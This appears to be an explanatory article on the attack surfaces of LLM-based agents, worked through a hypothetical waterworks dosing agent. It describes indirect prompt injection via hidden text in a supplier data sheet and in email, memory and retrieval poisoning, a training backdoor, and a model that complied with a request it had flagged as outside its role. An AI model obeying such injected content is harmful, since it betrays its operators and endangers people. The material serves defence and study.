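# Attack surfaces of autonomous agents: software, hardware and communication channels in different deployment environments

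## What an attack surface is and what an autonomous agent consists of

An autonomous agent is a computer system that observes, decides and acts towards a goal with little human direction. Most agents that companies now deploy use a language model, or a model that handles images as well as text, to choose their next action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that such a system keeps track of its state over many turns and changes its environment by calling external tools or messaging other agents. An agent also includes ordinary software, a computer, network connections and sometimes machinery, and an attacker can start with any of them.

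The glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A point therefore belongs to an agent's attack surface even if every attack on it has failed so far.

A house's attack surface includes its doors, its windows and the telephone on which a stranger might talk a resident into opening up. A worn lock on the back door is a vulnerability, picking that lock is an attack mechanism, and the loss of jewellery is the consequence. Replacing the lock removes the vulnerability, but the door remains part of the attack surface unless the owner bricks up the doorway. A burglar with a stolen key can get in even if the lock has no fault. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so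 a habit of leaving the key under the mat would also count. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, distinguishes a vulnerability from the impact of exploiting it.

People often confuse the mechanism of an attack on an agent with its entry point, which is the first part of the system that the attacker directly corrupts. The most common example is prompt injection, a mechanism in which a model wrongly treats text or other content as an instruction. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, points out that the injected text may come from the current user, a screen in the room, a retrieved document or another robot. Each of these is a different entry point, and a filter on the user's chat box does not block text from the screen. The survey therefore classifies attacks by the first trust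 boundary the attacker breaks. A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

### One action, part by part

A hypothetical agent at a waterworks reads the levels in the storage tanks every hour and proposes a chlorine dose, which a human operator accepts or rejects. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much makes the water unfit to drink. Chlorine levels also fall while water stands, so the right dose depends partly on how full the tanks are.

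The action starts from a task, which the operator has written in plain language: keep the chlorine in the outgoing water within a certain band. The model then needs a context, which is everything it receives to read on this occasion. Here that means the task, the latest tank levels, the notes from the last shift and perhaps a supplier's data sheet. The model does not collect this material. A layer of conventional software around it, the harness, does so. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes the division of labour in three steps:

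$$c_t = \phi_H(\tau_t, \rho), \qquad y_t \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad a_t = \psi_H(y_t, \tau_t, \rho)$$

At step $t$, the harness uses $\phi_H$ to build the context $c_t$ from the interaction history $\tau_t$ and stored material $\rho$, such as memory and installed plugins. The model $M_\theta$ then generates an output $y_t$. The sign $\sim$ means that the output is sampled from a range of possible ones, so the same context can lead to different answers. The harness then uses $\psi_H$ to convert the output into an action $a_t$. The model therefore works only with what $\phi_H$ passes in and affects the outside world only through $\psi_H$. An attacker who can alter either function can steer the agent without changing the model.

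Memory is the part of the stored material that carries over from earlier work, such as a note that the dose had to rise during last summer's heatwave. Once it has the context, the model produces a plan: fetch the current levels, fetch the outflow, work out a dose, and submit it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the planner, which breaks a task into steps, from the actor, which carries them out. In a simple agent, one model does both.

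An agent usually carries out a step by calling a tool, which is a program or service it can use to act. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which only fetch information, from execution tools, which change something. The waterworks agent has a retrieval tool for the tank levels and an execution tool that places a proposed dose in front of the operator. Whatever a tool returns goes back into the context, and the cycle repeats. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on tool-using agents, describes this loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, tool output re-enters planning as if it were authoritative, although it comes from the least trusted party in the system. At the waterworks, a remark typed into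 the maintenance log reaches the model in the same stream of text as the operator's task.

To use its tools, the agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity to other systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn in their guidance on agentic AI that attackers can steal credentials that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. Credentials are often stored on the host computer, the machine that runs the harness. *MalTool* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the agent's memory, reference documents and credentials are all in the host's file system. Anyone who controls that machine can probably read all of them.

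The software runs on chips, which also hold the data while the agent works. If the waterworks runs its own model, the chips are in its own building. If it rents a model from a supplier, some of them are in a data centre that no one at the waterworks has visited, and the list of credentials also includes a key for the supplier's service.

At the physical end, sensors measure the water in the tanks and a motor drives the chlorine pump. Network links connect the sensors to the controller, the controller to the host, and the host to the model's supplier. An hour later the sensors measure the water again, and the next context contains the results of the last decision. A small error can grow in a loop like this because each wrong action alters the next observation, as Liu and colleagues stress for robots.

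Suppose someone makes a level sensor report that a tank is fuller than it is. The model, harness and credentials all work as designed and the plan is sensible, but the proposed dose is wrong. A list of the agent's parts therefore has to include everything from the task to the motor. Kim and colleagues count a single route of attack for a simple chatbot, from the user's input to the model's output. An agent with tools, memory and a connection to its surroundings has many more. They argue that those surroundings largely determine both the agent's attack surface and what its owners should defend first.

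### What an attacker can damage

Confidentiality means only people and programs with permission can see information, such as the drawings of the dosing station. Integrity means nobody improperly changes or destroys data or equipment settings, so the level on the screen matches the level in the tank. Availability means the system and its data are reliably accessible in time when someone needs them.

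An agent that only handles documents can do serious harm in all these respects, but its owner can often restore a damaged file from a backup. Physical safety joins the list when an agent moves equipment, because mistakes such as badly overdosing drinking water can harm people's health irreversibly. In its 2023 guide to the security of industrial systems, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, whereas office computing gives priority to the confidentiality and integrity of data. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, which would rule out a login procedure that keeps an operator from the controls in an emergency.

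Safety covers accidental faults as well as the intentional harm that security deals with. A worn level sensor and a tampered one can lead to the same wrong dose, so Liu and colleagues recommend recording the adversary, the entry point and the physical result separately.

### The vocabulary of an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST gives OT a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. NIST's 2023 guide is still the standard introduction, though NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision in January 2026.

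The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the difference. A setpoint might be a chlorine dose in milligrams per litre. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. The PLC at the waterworks adjusts the dosing pump continuously without the agent's help. Once an hour, the agent proposes a new setpoint. If the operator accepts it, the PLC will hold the water to that value even if it is a bad one.

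Operators monitor and control the plant through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which collects readings from many controllers that may be kilometres apart and can send new setpoints back to them. NIST gives polling intervals of 5 or 60 seconds as examples. The operator screen, or human-machine interface, displays readings and alarms and accepts commands. Operators normally see the process only through this screen, so a false value on it can mislead even a careful operator.

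Some plants also have an independent safety system with its own sensors, logic and means of acting. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. NIST associates full systems of this kind with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. The imagined waterworks has a modest equivalent, a separate chlorine analyser that stops the dosing pump above a certain concentration. Engineers traditionally kept such systems physically apart from the ordinary controls. Some newer designs let the two exchange data, which is convenient but weakens the separation.

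The Purdue model divides an industrial network into levels by how close the equipment is to the physical process. The middle column below follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

| Purdue level | What is there | At the imagined waterworks |
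|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Level sensors, dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | The PLC that holds the chlorine dose |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: SCADA, operator screens | The screen on which the operator accepts or rejects a dose |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including databases of past readings | The record of tank levels and doses |
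| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Email, purchasing, staff records |

CISA places language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data that the plant exports, and advises that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. The waterworks agent reaches further down than is usual, because its proposals can end up in a PLC at level 1. The agent has no connection to the separate analyser.

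### Three kinds of attacker

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, on purpose, by mistake or under pressure. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* uses a broader definition, which covers anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including former staff. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* counts complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones, so an operator who accepts every proposed dose without looking at it can be an insider threat without intending harm.

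An outside physical attacker has no authorised access and must reach or come near the equipment, for example by climbing the fence of an unstaffed pumping station or parking within range of its radio link. A remote attacker also lacks authorised access but works over a network from a distance. These attackers can work together. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for nuclear sites, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), warns of insiders who collude with each other or with someone outside.

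Kim and colleagues instead classify attackers by how much of the agent they can reach. An external adversary can only plant material that the agent may later read, a user-level adversary can write into the agent's input, and an internal adversary can access components such as the model or the memory. The two schemes can classify the same person differently. A laboratory technician who is allowed to write in the maintenance log but has no access to the agent is an insider at the waterworks but an external adversary in Kim and colleagues' scheme.

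A remote attacker who steals credentials gains some of an insider's power and can look identical to an insider on the network. The IAEA attributes an insider's power to access, authority and knowledge, and counts remote computer access as access. A remote attacker with an operator's password therefore has access and some of the operator's authority. The password may be enough to accept a dangerous dose, but it does not get the attacker through the gate or provide the operator's years of experience with the plant. Rex Booth, head of information security at the identity-software company SailPoint, observes in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that legitimate credentials make it very hard to tell malice from an honest mistake or a compromised account.

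Booth would also count AI agents themselves as insiders, because a hijacked agent serves an attacker while using the access its owner gave it. The waterworks agent, for example, is already logged in, so a remote attacker who gets a false instruction into its context does not need to steal a password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also describe how an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat while the agent appears to function normally.

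## How to map an agent's attack surface

A map of an agent's attack surface shows who can give input to each part of the system and what that input can eventually cause. The five steps in making one are to list the parts, draw the flows of data and commands between them, mark the trust boundaries, name everyone who can write to each flow, and trace each entry point to the most harmful action it can lead to. The waterworks agent is small enough to map on one page.

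### From parts to routes

The list of parts runs from the operator's written task to the motor on the dosing pump. It should describe the system as it runs today, because owners often add tools after installation. An owner who cannot read the agent's code can question the agent instead. *Interrogators* (2025), from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, introduces Agent Interrogator, an open-source program that uses a language model to ask the questions. The institute tested the program on three versions of a deliberately vulnerable practice agent: a basic one, one with added Gmail tools and one with no tools. Any tool the program reported for the version without tools had to be a false alarm.

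Each flow then gets an arrow, with data and commands in different colours. Tank levels travel from the sensors through the PLC and the site's database to the host computer. A proposed dose travels the other way and becomes a command when the operator accepts it. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, list the ways outside data can reach a program directly: a caller passes it data, the program reads a stored file, or the program calls another system and receives a reply. Stored files and replies are easy to leave out of the drawing because the agent starts the exchange. The maintenance log and the supplier's data sheet reach the waterworks agent this way. Arrows that leave the system matter too, since an attacker may want to read what the agent sends to the model's supplier.

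The trust boundaries go across the arrows. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, marks seven, including those between the user and the agent, outside content and the agent, and the agent's memory and its future sessions. The memory boundary is hard to draw because it separates two points in time. A note the agent saves in March may return as context in June, when nobody remembers where it came from.

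Some boundaries on the map cannot be enforced inside the model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), which analyses rented models, the developer's instructions in a context should outrank the user's input, which should outrank retrieved documents, web pages and tool output. Current models have no point at which to enforce that order, because they receive all of this text as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). The owner can still mark the boundary on the map, but a working check has to sit between the model's output and the tools.

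The agent's owner should identify who can write to a flow by checking who holds the passwords, permissions and keys, since job titles can mislead. Anyone who can reach a level sensor can in effect write to the flow of tank levels. *SoK* also warns of people who never use the agent, such as the owner of a website it reads, and of outside services that an attacker has taken over. Messages from both arrive through a channel the agent's owner has approved.

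For the last step, *SoK* defines a measure called privilege-escalation distance:

$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

$G$ is the map, $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs and $\Pi$ is the set of privileged actions, such as changing a setpoint. The distance is the number of arrows on the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action. The route by which a false note in the maintenance log can change the dose has five arrows, going from the log to the context, the model, the harness, the operator's screen and then the PLC. Someone who plugs a laptop into the PLC's maintenance port needs only one arrow, so the distance for the whole waterworks is 1.

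A longer distance generally means more barriers, but the measure counts every arrow equally, whether its barrier is a locked steel cabinet or an operator who accepts proposals out of habit. It is therefore better for finding shortcuts than for ranking them.

The trace should continue through the safeguards to the physical result. The separate chlorine analyser makes it hard for an attacker who controls only the setpoint to overdose the town, but it doesn't protect against too little chlorine. Underdosing is therefore the worst result on most of the routes below.

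| Entry | Who can write there | Route | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance log | Technicians, or anyone with a technician's password | Context, model, harness, operator's screen, PLC | The operator accepts too low a dose |
| Supplier's data sheet on the web | The supplier, or anyone who controls its website | Context, model, harness, operator's screen, PLC | The operator accepts too low a dose |
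| Level sensor | Anyone who can reach the tank | PLC, database, context, then as above | The operator accepts a wrong dose that fits the readings on the screen |
| Link that carries accepted doses | Anyone who controls that part of the network | PLC | The dose falls without the operator's consent |
| Maintenance port | Anyone who can open the cabinet | PLC | The dose falls without the operator's consent |

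### Deciding which parts to trust

Marking a boundary means deciding which side deserves more trust. The trusted computing base is security engineers' term for the parts that everything else depends on. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines it as the code and data whose integrity and confidentiality an attacker cannot affect. The base normally contains a reference monitor, which checks each request from the untrusted parts against a security policy and approves or rejects it. Every part of the base must be protected from tampering, so a smaller base is easier to defend.

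Researchers disagree about whether an agent's model belongs in the trusted computing base. *SoK* includes any component whose compromise would undermine the system's security. That covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the software that confines and checks tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the software that indexes the organisation's own documents for search. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for the software beneath agents, excludes the model, along with summarisers and classifiers, because an attacker may influence their outputs. Its base contains only conventional components that always apply the same rule to the same input, and every model output must pass through them before it can change anything.

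The two positions are compatible. The weights file needs protection because someone who alters it can change everything the model does. Even an unaltered model can produce harmful output after reading a harmful document, so its output also needs checking. *SoK* itself describes the model as an untrusted generator of code.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a stricter version for agents that delegate work to each other. It treats instructions in ordinary language as data, never as permission to act, no matter who wrote them. Permission comes only from a signed record kept by the surrounding software. Under that rule, the agent could not bypass the approval screen even if the waterworks operator typed an order to do so.

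*Bounded Agents* also assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions, which excludes the delayed attacks through memory that *Clawed and Dangerous* describes. An owner whose agent keeps notes from one day to the next cannot rely on that assumption. The design also treats the approval service as trusted. This assumption covers only the software, and even a sound service offers little protection if the person using it approves everything.

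### Classifying an attack by the first boundary it breaks

A map is also useful for sorting reports of attacks, provided everyone places the same attack at the same point. Liu and colleagues record each one as a set of four items:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

$B_0$ is the first trust boundary the attacker breaks, and $M$ is the mechanism. $P$ is the path of further boundaries the attack crosses, and $E$ is the final effect. For a false instruction in the maintenance log, $B_0$ is the boundary around the agent's context and $M$ is prompt injection. The path runs through the plan and the tool that submits the dose, and the effect is badly treated water.

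Under this rule, the entry point does not depend on where the damage appears. If a malicious instruction makes a robot drive into a wall, the entry point is the instruction. The motors count as the entry point only if the attacker manipulates them directly.

Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve classes of entry point and arrange them in five layers, from the supply chain to physical execution. They call each class an attack surface, whereas in NIST's usage an agent's attack surface would be all twelve together. The table instead groups the classes by the kind of defence they mainly need, and its last column gives the number of attack studies, out of 58, that involve each class.

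| Group | Class of entry point | What the attacker corrupts first | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Model, data and supply chain | Training data, model files or bought-in components, before deployment | 16 |
| Software | User instructions | The task that comes through the authorised user's channel | 15 |
| Software | Context and memory | Retrieved documents, tool results, saved notes | 2 |
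| Software | Meaning in the physical surroundings | Signs, screens and labels that the camera reads correctly | 10 |
| Software | World state | The agent's record of positions, objects and feedback | 4 |
| Software | Internal reasoning | The model's intermediate steps | 12 |
| Software | Task planning | Goals and the order of steps | 17 |
| Software | Action interfaces | Code, tool calls and movement commands | 29 |
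| Hardware | Perception and sensors | Raw images, sound and other signals | 29 |
| Hardware | Execution control | Motor commands, stopping and safety shutdown | 5 |
| Communication | Middleware, networks and outside services | Messages between components, credentials, remote models | 6 |
| Communication | Other agents and robots | Their messages and shared memory | 4 |

The grouping is rough, since stolen credentials are as much a software problem as a communication problem. The twelve classes don't specifically include processor chips or a controller's maintenance port, so a plant owner has to add those to the map.

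Attacks that involve a camera are the hardest to classify. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the wrong object because of something in its view. One possible cause is a printed sign that the robot reads correctly and then obeys. The fault is that the robot treats the sign as an order. The sentence may be harmless in itself, in which case a filter for malicious text would find nothing. Liu and colleagues place this attack under meaning in the physical surroundings, and the defence is to limit what text in those surroundings is allowed to change. Experimenters have tried such signs on real robots.

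The cause could also be a patterned patch that distorts the camera image until the model mistakes one object for another. The raw observation is then wrong, so the entry point is perception, and the defender needs a system that recognises objects reliably despite the patch. If the patch is designed to derail the model's reasoning, the entry point is still perception, but the record lists reasoning as the internal target.

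In a third version, someone planted a backdoor during training that makes the arm malfunction whenever a particular mug is in view. Liu and colleagues assign this attack to the supply chain, because the malicious behaviour was in the model before the robot encountered the mug. Better cameras would not help, since the mug is real and the camera already records it correctly. Ordinary acceptance tests may not help either, because good backdoors are designed to preserve normal performance. The defender has to examine where the training data came from and whether anyone has altered the model's files.

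For mixed cases, the survey provides twelve questions in a fixed order, and the first one answered yes determines the entry point. The first question is whether tampering occurred before deployment, so the backdoor counts as a supply-chain attack even though its trigger is visible.

The rule works less well for models that convert camera images directly into movements. These models may have no separate plan or world state to inspect, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that classifying attacks on them takes judgement. The first boundary also need not be the best place for a defence. For example, an owner who cannot remove every sign from a public building may do better to restrict the arm's movements.

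### What researchers have attacked so far

The attack surface looks different for an agent in an office. *SoK* lists ten classes, none of which is a sensor or a motor: user input, retrieved content, the formatting of tool calls, the boundary of the sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a running program can touch), file access, the scope of access tokens, the indexer that files documents for search, the retriever that finds them, long-term memory, and audit records. Four of these (retrieved content, the indexer, the retriever and memory) fit inside the single class that Liu and colleagues call context and memory.

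Liu and colleagues' twelve classes don't include a separate one for audit records, although an attacker who can edit these records can hide what happened. The owner of an agent that only handles documents can start from the ten classes, and the owner of a robot can start from the twelve. The waterworks needs both lists because its agent reads documents and its output can reach a pump.

Researchers have covered the field unevenly. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack studies up to 15 August 2026. Perception and action interfaces have the highest counts, at 29 studies each, while world state appears in four and context and memory in only two. A study can count under several classes, so the counts across all classes add up to 149, or about 2.6 classes per study.

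The classes also include points that an attack passes through after entry. The survey lists RoboPAIR, an automated search for instructions that make robots act dangerously, under action interfaces, even though the attacker enters through the user's instructions. No study in the survey's full list has action interfaces as its only class. The figure of 29 therefore measures how often an attack reached or targeted that interface, not how often attackers started there.

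Even a clean count of entry points would not measure risk. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the popularity of models that turn images and language directly into actions, and to the ease of building numerical tests for them. These models account for 25 of the 58 studies. Memory, cloud services and coordination between robots may matter a great deal in working systems that few researchers have attacked. The count of two studies on context and memory, for example, does not show how often someone falsifies a maintenance log. Estimating that would require incident reports from the organisations that run agents, and the number of agents in use.

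Defence research is even more lopsided. Of 61 defence studies in the same survey, 46 cover action interfaces, two cover context and memory, and two cover middleware and networks. Checking the final action is valuable because it works regardless of how the attacker got in. But the check can still pass a dangerous action that looks correct, such as a chlorine dose that would be right if the reported tank level were accurate.

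### Weighing damage against effort

The finished map may contain dozens of entries, so the owner has to choose where to start, and the oldest approach is to count. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its known bugs. As Manadhata and Wing recount, the three applied the idea to seven versions of Windows by picking twenty kinds of feature that attackers had often used, weighting them by expert judgement and adding up the results. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest total, which matched its reputation and its resistance to the computer worms of the time. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to set the weights and had to count every kind of feature equally.

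Their own metric replaces the expert's weight with a ratio of damage potential to effort. It adds up the ratios separately for the system's methods $m$ (pieces of program code that exchange data with the outside), its channels $c$ (such as network connections) and its data items $i$ (such as files):

$$\left\langle \sum_{m} \frac{d_m}{e_m},\ \ \sum_{c} \frac{d_c}{e_c},\ \ \sum_{i} \frac{d_i}{e_i} \right\rangle$$

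*Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) extends the metric to computer-controlled machinery. The damage $d$ depends on a method's privileges, a channel's type or a data item's type, and the effort $e$ depends on the access rights an attacker must first acquire. Code that runs with full control of the computer and accepts input from anyone therefore contributes a lot to the attack surface.

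Manadhata and Wing use the result only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two rival mail servers. A high total means that an attacker could probably exploit any faults in the code with less effort and do more damage, not that the code has many faults.

A simplified version of the ratio can rank the entries of a single system, although its inventors did not have this use in mind. Suppose the waterworks scores damage and effort from 1 to 5. Anyone can publish a web page that the agent might read, so the effort is 1, but the page can only lead to a proposal that the operator sees first, so the damage is 2. The plant link, which carries accepted doses to the PLC, allows damage of 5, but an attacker must first get deep into the network, so the effort is 4. The maintenance port also allows damage of 5, but it is in a locked cabinet behind a fence, so the effort is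 5.

| Entry | Damage | Effort | Score | Score if many contractors hold the cabinet key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web reading | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plant link | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Maintenance port | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The port ranks last as long as few people can open the cabinet. If the waterworks has given keys to many contractors over the years, the effort for any of them drops to 1 and the port ranks first, even though the software, controller and lock are unchanged. The port is still as hard to reach for a remote attacker in another country. Because effort depends on the attacker, a plant that expects both insiders and outsiders needs a separate effort column for each.

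A small change in one estimate can change the ranking. If the waterworks rates the effort of planting a persuasive web page at 2, web reading falls to 1 and ties with the locked port at the bottom. Dividing harm by effort also hides the scale of the harm, so a prank that anybody could play (1/1) gets the same score as a poisoned water supply (5/5). A plant that ranks by expected loss has to estimate likelihood and harm separately.

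Later researchers have added more evidence to the formula. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* keeps the ratio but combines it with public catalogues of known software flaws, and gives each application a score between 0 and 1. Such catalogues are useful for old software in a control room, but they contain no entry for a contractor's key. For the agent platform OpenClaw, *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) multiplies four quantities for each exposed interface and adds up the products:

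$$S = \sum_i P_i\, I_i\, \gamma_i\, \lambda_i$$

$P_i$ is the measured probability that an attack on interface $i$ succeeds, and $I_i$ is the importance of what the attack affects. $\gamma_i$ reflects how much privilege the attacker gains, and $\lambda_i$ reflects how long the weakness stays open. Measured probabilities are better than guessed scores from 1 to 5, but they hold only for the type of attacker tested.

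A lower score can also come from a bad decision. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface, because the software has its own interfaces, but doesn't necessarily make the system safer. The same survey discusses a proposal to count only the parts of the surface that attackers have already used. That works for analysing old incidents, but attackers may next get in through a port that nobody has touched in ten years.

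The most serious omission is chains of weak points. *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems* (2020) notes that many of these metrics grade a whole system rather than its individual vulnerabilities, though some researchers have begun to consider coordinated attacks. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* adds a second measure, called curvature, for cases where a small gain in the attacker's abilities opens several dependent routes at once.

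At the waterworks, such a chain could start with an administrator who leaves a password for the plant link on the agent's host computer. A web page that hijacks the agent might then reach the link without the operator seeing anything, causing damage rated 5 for an effort rated close to 1. The separate scores for those two entries would still be 2 and 1.25, so the danger is visible only on a map that includes an arrow from the host to the plant link.

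## Software: the text, images and memories an agent takes in

An attacker who cannot reach an agent's code, passwords or hardware can still write something for the agent to read. Conventional software can defend well against hostile text by keeping data separate from commands. A well-built database program, for example, stores whatever a customer types as their name without ever running it as a command. A language model lacks this separation because it receives instructions and outside data in a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give higher-ranking instructions priority, but training only makes this behaviour likely and does not guarantee it.

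*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose system prompt restricted it to recipes. An attacker's message said the restriction had ended and asked for a reason to recycle. The model's reply stated that recycling was outside its role but still answered the question, so recognising the request as forbidden did not stop the model from complying.

That injection was direct because it came from the person giving the agent its task. An indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads while working for someone else, who may never see the injected text.

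### From a data sheet to a wrong dose

Suppose an attacker takes over the website of the waterworks' chlorine supplier. The attacker adds white text on a white background to the product's data sheet, instructing any AI system to recommend a low dose. A person who opens the page sees nothing unusual.

At the next hourly run, the harness downloads the sheet and extracts its text without the colour of the letters, so the hidden passage looks like the rest. The harness places this text in the context along with the operator's task and the tank levels. The model treats the passage as an instruction and writes a plan to submit a low dose, with a technical-sounding reason. The harness converts the plan into a call to the proposal tool, using the agent's credentials, and the tool accepts it as an ordinary request from an authorised program. The operator reads a plausible proposal and approves it,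 and the PLC holds the water to the new setpoint.

Only the model's step went wrong. The harness could have removed the invisible letters, but the attacker could have put the same passage in a visible footnote. A filter could have flagged the passage before the model read it, and the proposal tool could have rejected a dose that did not fit the tank levels, whatever the stated reason.

Most office agents have no human operator to check their actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an attacker. A hijacked agent follows them when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

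### Where the text comes from

Requests from users need a different defence from an agent's other inputs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's computers. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. The request contains no trick for a filter to detect, so the harness would have to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's.

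Developers have made models much better at resisting users who try to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a resistance rate of 99.99% in the company's own tests. This resistance would not protect the firewall logs if no higher-ranking instruction covered them.

Web pages and email are open to far more people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a phishing email could lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. After OpenAI launched its browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, several security researchers manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks some attack methods against such browsers are likely to persist.

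Many people can usually add files to an organisation's own document store, so it is less safe than it seems. The harness typically searches the store for passages that resemble the current question and places the best matches in the context. An attacker therefore needs a passage that the search will rank highly and the model will act on. The passage may contain an instruction or only a false claim, such as an altered laboratory report that understates how much chlorine the water needs. Planting either kind of passage is called retrieval poisoning. False claims are harder to catch because a filter that looks for instructions will not find them. Restricting who can add and edit documents helps protect against both.

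Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that what such an agent observes can mix the user's wishes, harmless buttons, deceptive prompts and output from tools that an attacker controls. The screen can also change between when the agent looks and when it clicks, and a single click can confirm the deletion of a folder.

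Tests suggest that agents are easier to attack when they operate a screen than when they write code or call tools directly. In a benchmark that gave attackers up to 15 attempts, Anthropic reports a success rate against Fable 5.1 of 4.1% when it operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools directly. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, while a single attempt on a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time.

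Robots can also take in instructions from signs and labels, as the robot arm that obeyed a printed sign did. Unlike an email, a sign works only if the robot can read it from its own angle and distance, in the available light and with nothing in the way. A successful attack on a still photograph is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a moving robot. BadRobot, a study cited by Liu and colleagues, found a mismatch between a model's verbal refusals and the safety of its actions, so testers also have to watch what the robot does.

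A robot's owner can't safely make it ignore all writing. A hospital delivery robot, for example, should slow down at a wet-floor sign. The owner could allow signs to make the robot slower or more cautious, but not to give it a new destination or task. Someone could still use a false warning to block a corridor, but not to send the robot and its medicines elsewhere.

Descriptions of tools and messages from other agents end up in the same context, and attackers can plant instructions in those too.

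### Poisoned memories

An ordinary injection has to succeed while the agent is reading the attacker's text, but one saved in the agent's memory can take effect later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes agent memory as ranging from a buffer for the current conversation to a searchable store that the agent reads and writes over time. Poisoned text in the buffer is gone when the conversation ends, but if it reaches the store, it can affect the agent's work months later.

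At the waterworks, the poisoning could begin in March, when the agent reads a supplier's web page containing a false statement that the operator prefers low doses in warm weather. At the end of the session, the model summarises the session for future use, and the harness saves the summary. The statement is now a note in the agent's memory, with no record that it came from a web page. During a hot week in June, the harness searches the memory for notes about warm weather and puts this one in the context. The model relies on it and proposes a low dose. By then the supplier may have repaired its website, and an investigator who looks only at what the agent read in June will not find the attack.

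A single exposure can cause harm repeatedly if the note stays in the store, even when the model rarely acts on it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the search retrieves the note in 5% of the hourly runs and the model acts on it in 10% of those cases. In 30 days the agent runs 720 times, so it retrieves the note about 36 times and makes three or four wrong proposals.

The obvious remedy is to store the source with each note, so that a claim from a web page is still marked as one when the agent reads it later. The harness could also ask the operator to confirm anything presented as a standing preference, and delete notes after a set time. Deletion could also remove genuine notes, such as one about a summer heatwave that is useful mainly a year later. After any successful injection, the owner needs to search the agent's memory as well as remove the original text.

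Research on memory is also scarce for agents other than robots. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agents and security and found that most defences target injection, with less work on poisoning.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the safeguards in place. System cards, in which developers publish test results for a new model, now include much of this detail.

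The best common benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions in hijacking agents. Gray Swan built it from the winning attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The edition in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The attacks are fixed, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted.

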